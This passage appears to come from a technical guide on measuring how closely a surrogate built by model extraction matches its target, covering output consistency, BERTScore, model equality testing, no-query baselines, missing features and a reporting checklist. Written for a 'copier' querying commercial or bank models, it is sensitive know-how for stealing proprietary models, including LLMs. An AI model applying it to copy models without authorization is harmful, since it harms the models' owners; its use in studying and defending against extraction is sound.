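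Some classifiers give different answers to the same input. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies this in networks that process information as pulses and return partly random labels. The researchers queried the target 25 times with each input and recorded the share of runs that gave the most frequent answer for that input. The average of these shares, which they call output consistency, estimates the highest expected agreement that any surrogate can reach if the evaluator queries the target once per input.

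The estimate is slightly too high, because chance inflates the share of the most frequent answer in a small sample. A target that chose randomly between two answers would have a true consistency of 50 percent, but 25 runs would give an estimate of 58 percent on average. Even so, repeating some queries is worthwhile with any commercial service. Repeating them at the start and end of the test can also show whether the company changed the model in between.

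For generated text, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) uses BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning, to compare the surrogate's and target's replies to 3,000 prompts. An average BERTScore of 0.9 does not mean that 90 percent of the replies agree. A high score doesn't rule out factual errors, so the evaluator needs to check facts separately. The paper's benchmark also measures accuracy on six tasks.

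*Model Equality Testing* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares collections of replies instead of individual pairs. The method's purpose is to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The evaluator collects many replies from each source and chooses a function k that gives a higher value to more similar texts. With x and x′ standing for replies from one source and y and y′ for replies from the other, the squared distance between the sources is

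E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E means the average. One choice of k compares replies position by position. If the average similarity is 0.40 within the target's replies, 0.42 within the surrogate's and 0.30 between the two, the squared distance is 0.22. The evaluator then mixes the replies, divides them at random into two new groups and recalculates. If random groups almost never produce a distance as large as the original one, the two sources probably differ.

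For a trained surrogate, the size of the distance is more useful than whether the test finds a difference. The surrogate will almost certainly differ from its target in some way, and a sensitive enough test with enough replies will detect it. If the test finds no difference, the sample may just have been too small, or k may have missed the relevant features. The copier should therefore compare the distance with two others: the distance between two batches of the target's own replies, and the distance between the target and a model trained without querying it.

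*DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that uses the internal probabilities of one of the two models. This suits a copier, who has full access to the surrogate. For each prompt, the evaluator gets one reply from the target and typically 100 from the surrogate, then uses the surrogate's probabilities to rank the target's reply among them. If the models behave identically, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. If the target's replies consistently rank near one end, the models differ.

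### Comparing the surrogate with other models

A no-query baseline is possible even when the target's training data are secret. In the loan example, the copier could train a model on public loan records and test it on the same 2,000 applications. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. On ImageNet, one such model agreed with the target almost as often as the surrogate did.

Because both models are tested on the same applications, the copier can compare them case by case. Suppose only the surrogate agrees with the bank on 90 applications, and only the baseline does on 50. The surrogate is then ahead by 40 applications, or 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The queries therefore probably helped, but the surrogate's 92.6 percent agreement with the bank is much less impressive given that the baseline reaches 90.6 percent.

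*SoK* recommends reporting fidelity at several points as the number of queries grows, rather than only at the end. If the curve starts with the no-query baseline, readers can see how much the queries improved fidelity and whether more would have helped.

The copier can't retrain the target but can train several surrogates on the same answers with different random choices. Suppose five surrogates agree with one another on 97 percent of the applications but with the bank on only about 92.6 percent. Random variation then explains little of the disagreement with the bank, and the copier should look for another cause, such as too few queries. If the surrogates agree with one another on only 93 percent, randomness could explain much more of it, and a majority vote among the five might match the bank more closely.

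All five surrogates learned from the same fixed set of answers, but the bank's own model might give different answers if the bank retrained it. This test does not measure that change. To estimate it, the copier could build a substitute target from similar data and train it several times, but the estimate would depend on how well the copier had guessed the bank's data and methods.

### When the copier's records are incomplete

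Sometimes a surrogate can't match the target because the copier lacks information that the target uses. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem in audits of risk scores in *Distill-and-Compare*. Their method uses records that already include the proprietary model's scores, so it needs no queries. They trained one easily interpreted model to imitate the scores and another to predict the actual outcomes, then compared the two. Differences can show where the proprietary model departs from those outcomes. The second model also resembles a no-query baseline, since it learns nothing from the target.

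They applied the method to four public datasets, including records from Lending Club, an online lender, and scores from COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They also devised a statistical test for missing features, which indicated that the COMPAS data published by the news organisation ProPublica probably lacked at least one key feature that the tool used.

A missing feature limits fidelity. Suppose a bank's model considers an applicant's account balance, which the records used to train the surrogate leave out, and approves 70 percent of a group of applicants who look identical in those records. The surrogate has to give them all the same answer, so it can agree with the bank's model on at most 70 percent of them. Neither more records of the same kind nor a better training method would raise this limit.

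### A checklist for reporting fidelity

A report on a surrogate should give:

- the service and model version, the dates of the queries, and how often repeated queries got the same answer;
- what the copier knew and had, including data, starting weights and the form of the target's answers;
- the number of queries used for training and for testing;
- how and when the copier chose each set of reference inputs, and any known overlap with the training data;
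- fidelity for each set and each relevant group, with the direction of disagreements;
- the weights behind any overall figure;
- how often each model gave each answer, with kappa or another chance-corrected measure;
- differences in scores where the target returns them, and both models' accuracy where true answers exist;
- the result of a no-query baseline on the same inputs, and the range across several surrogates;
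- 95 percent margins of error, or the 3/n limit if the models never disagreed.
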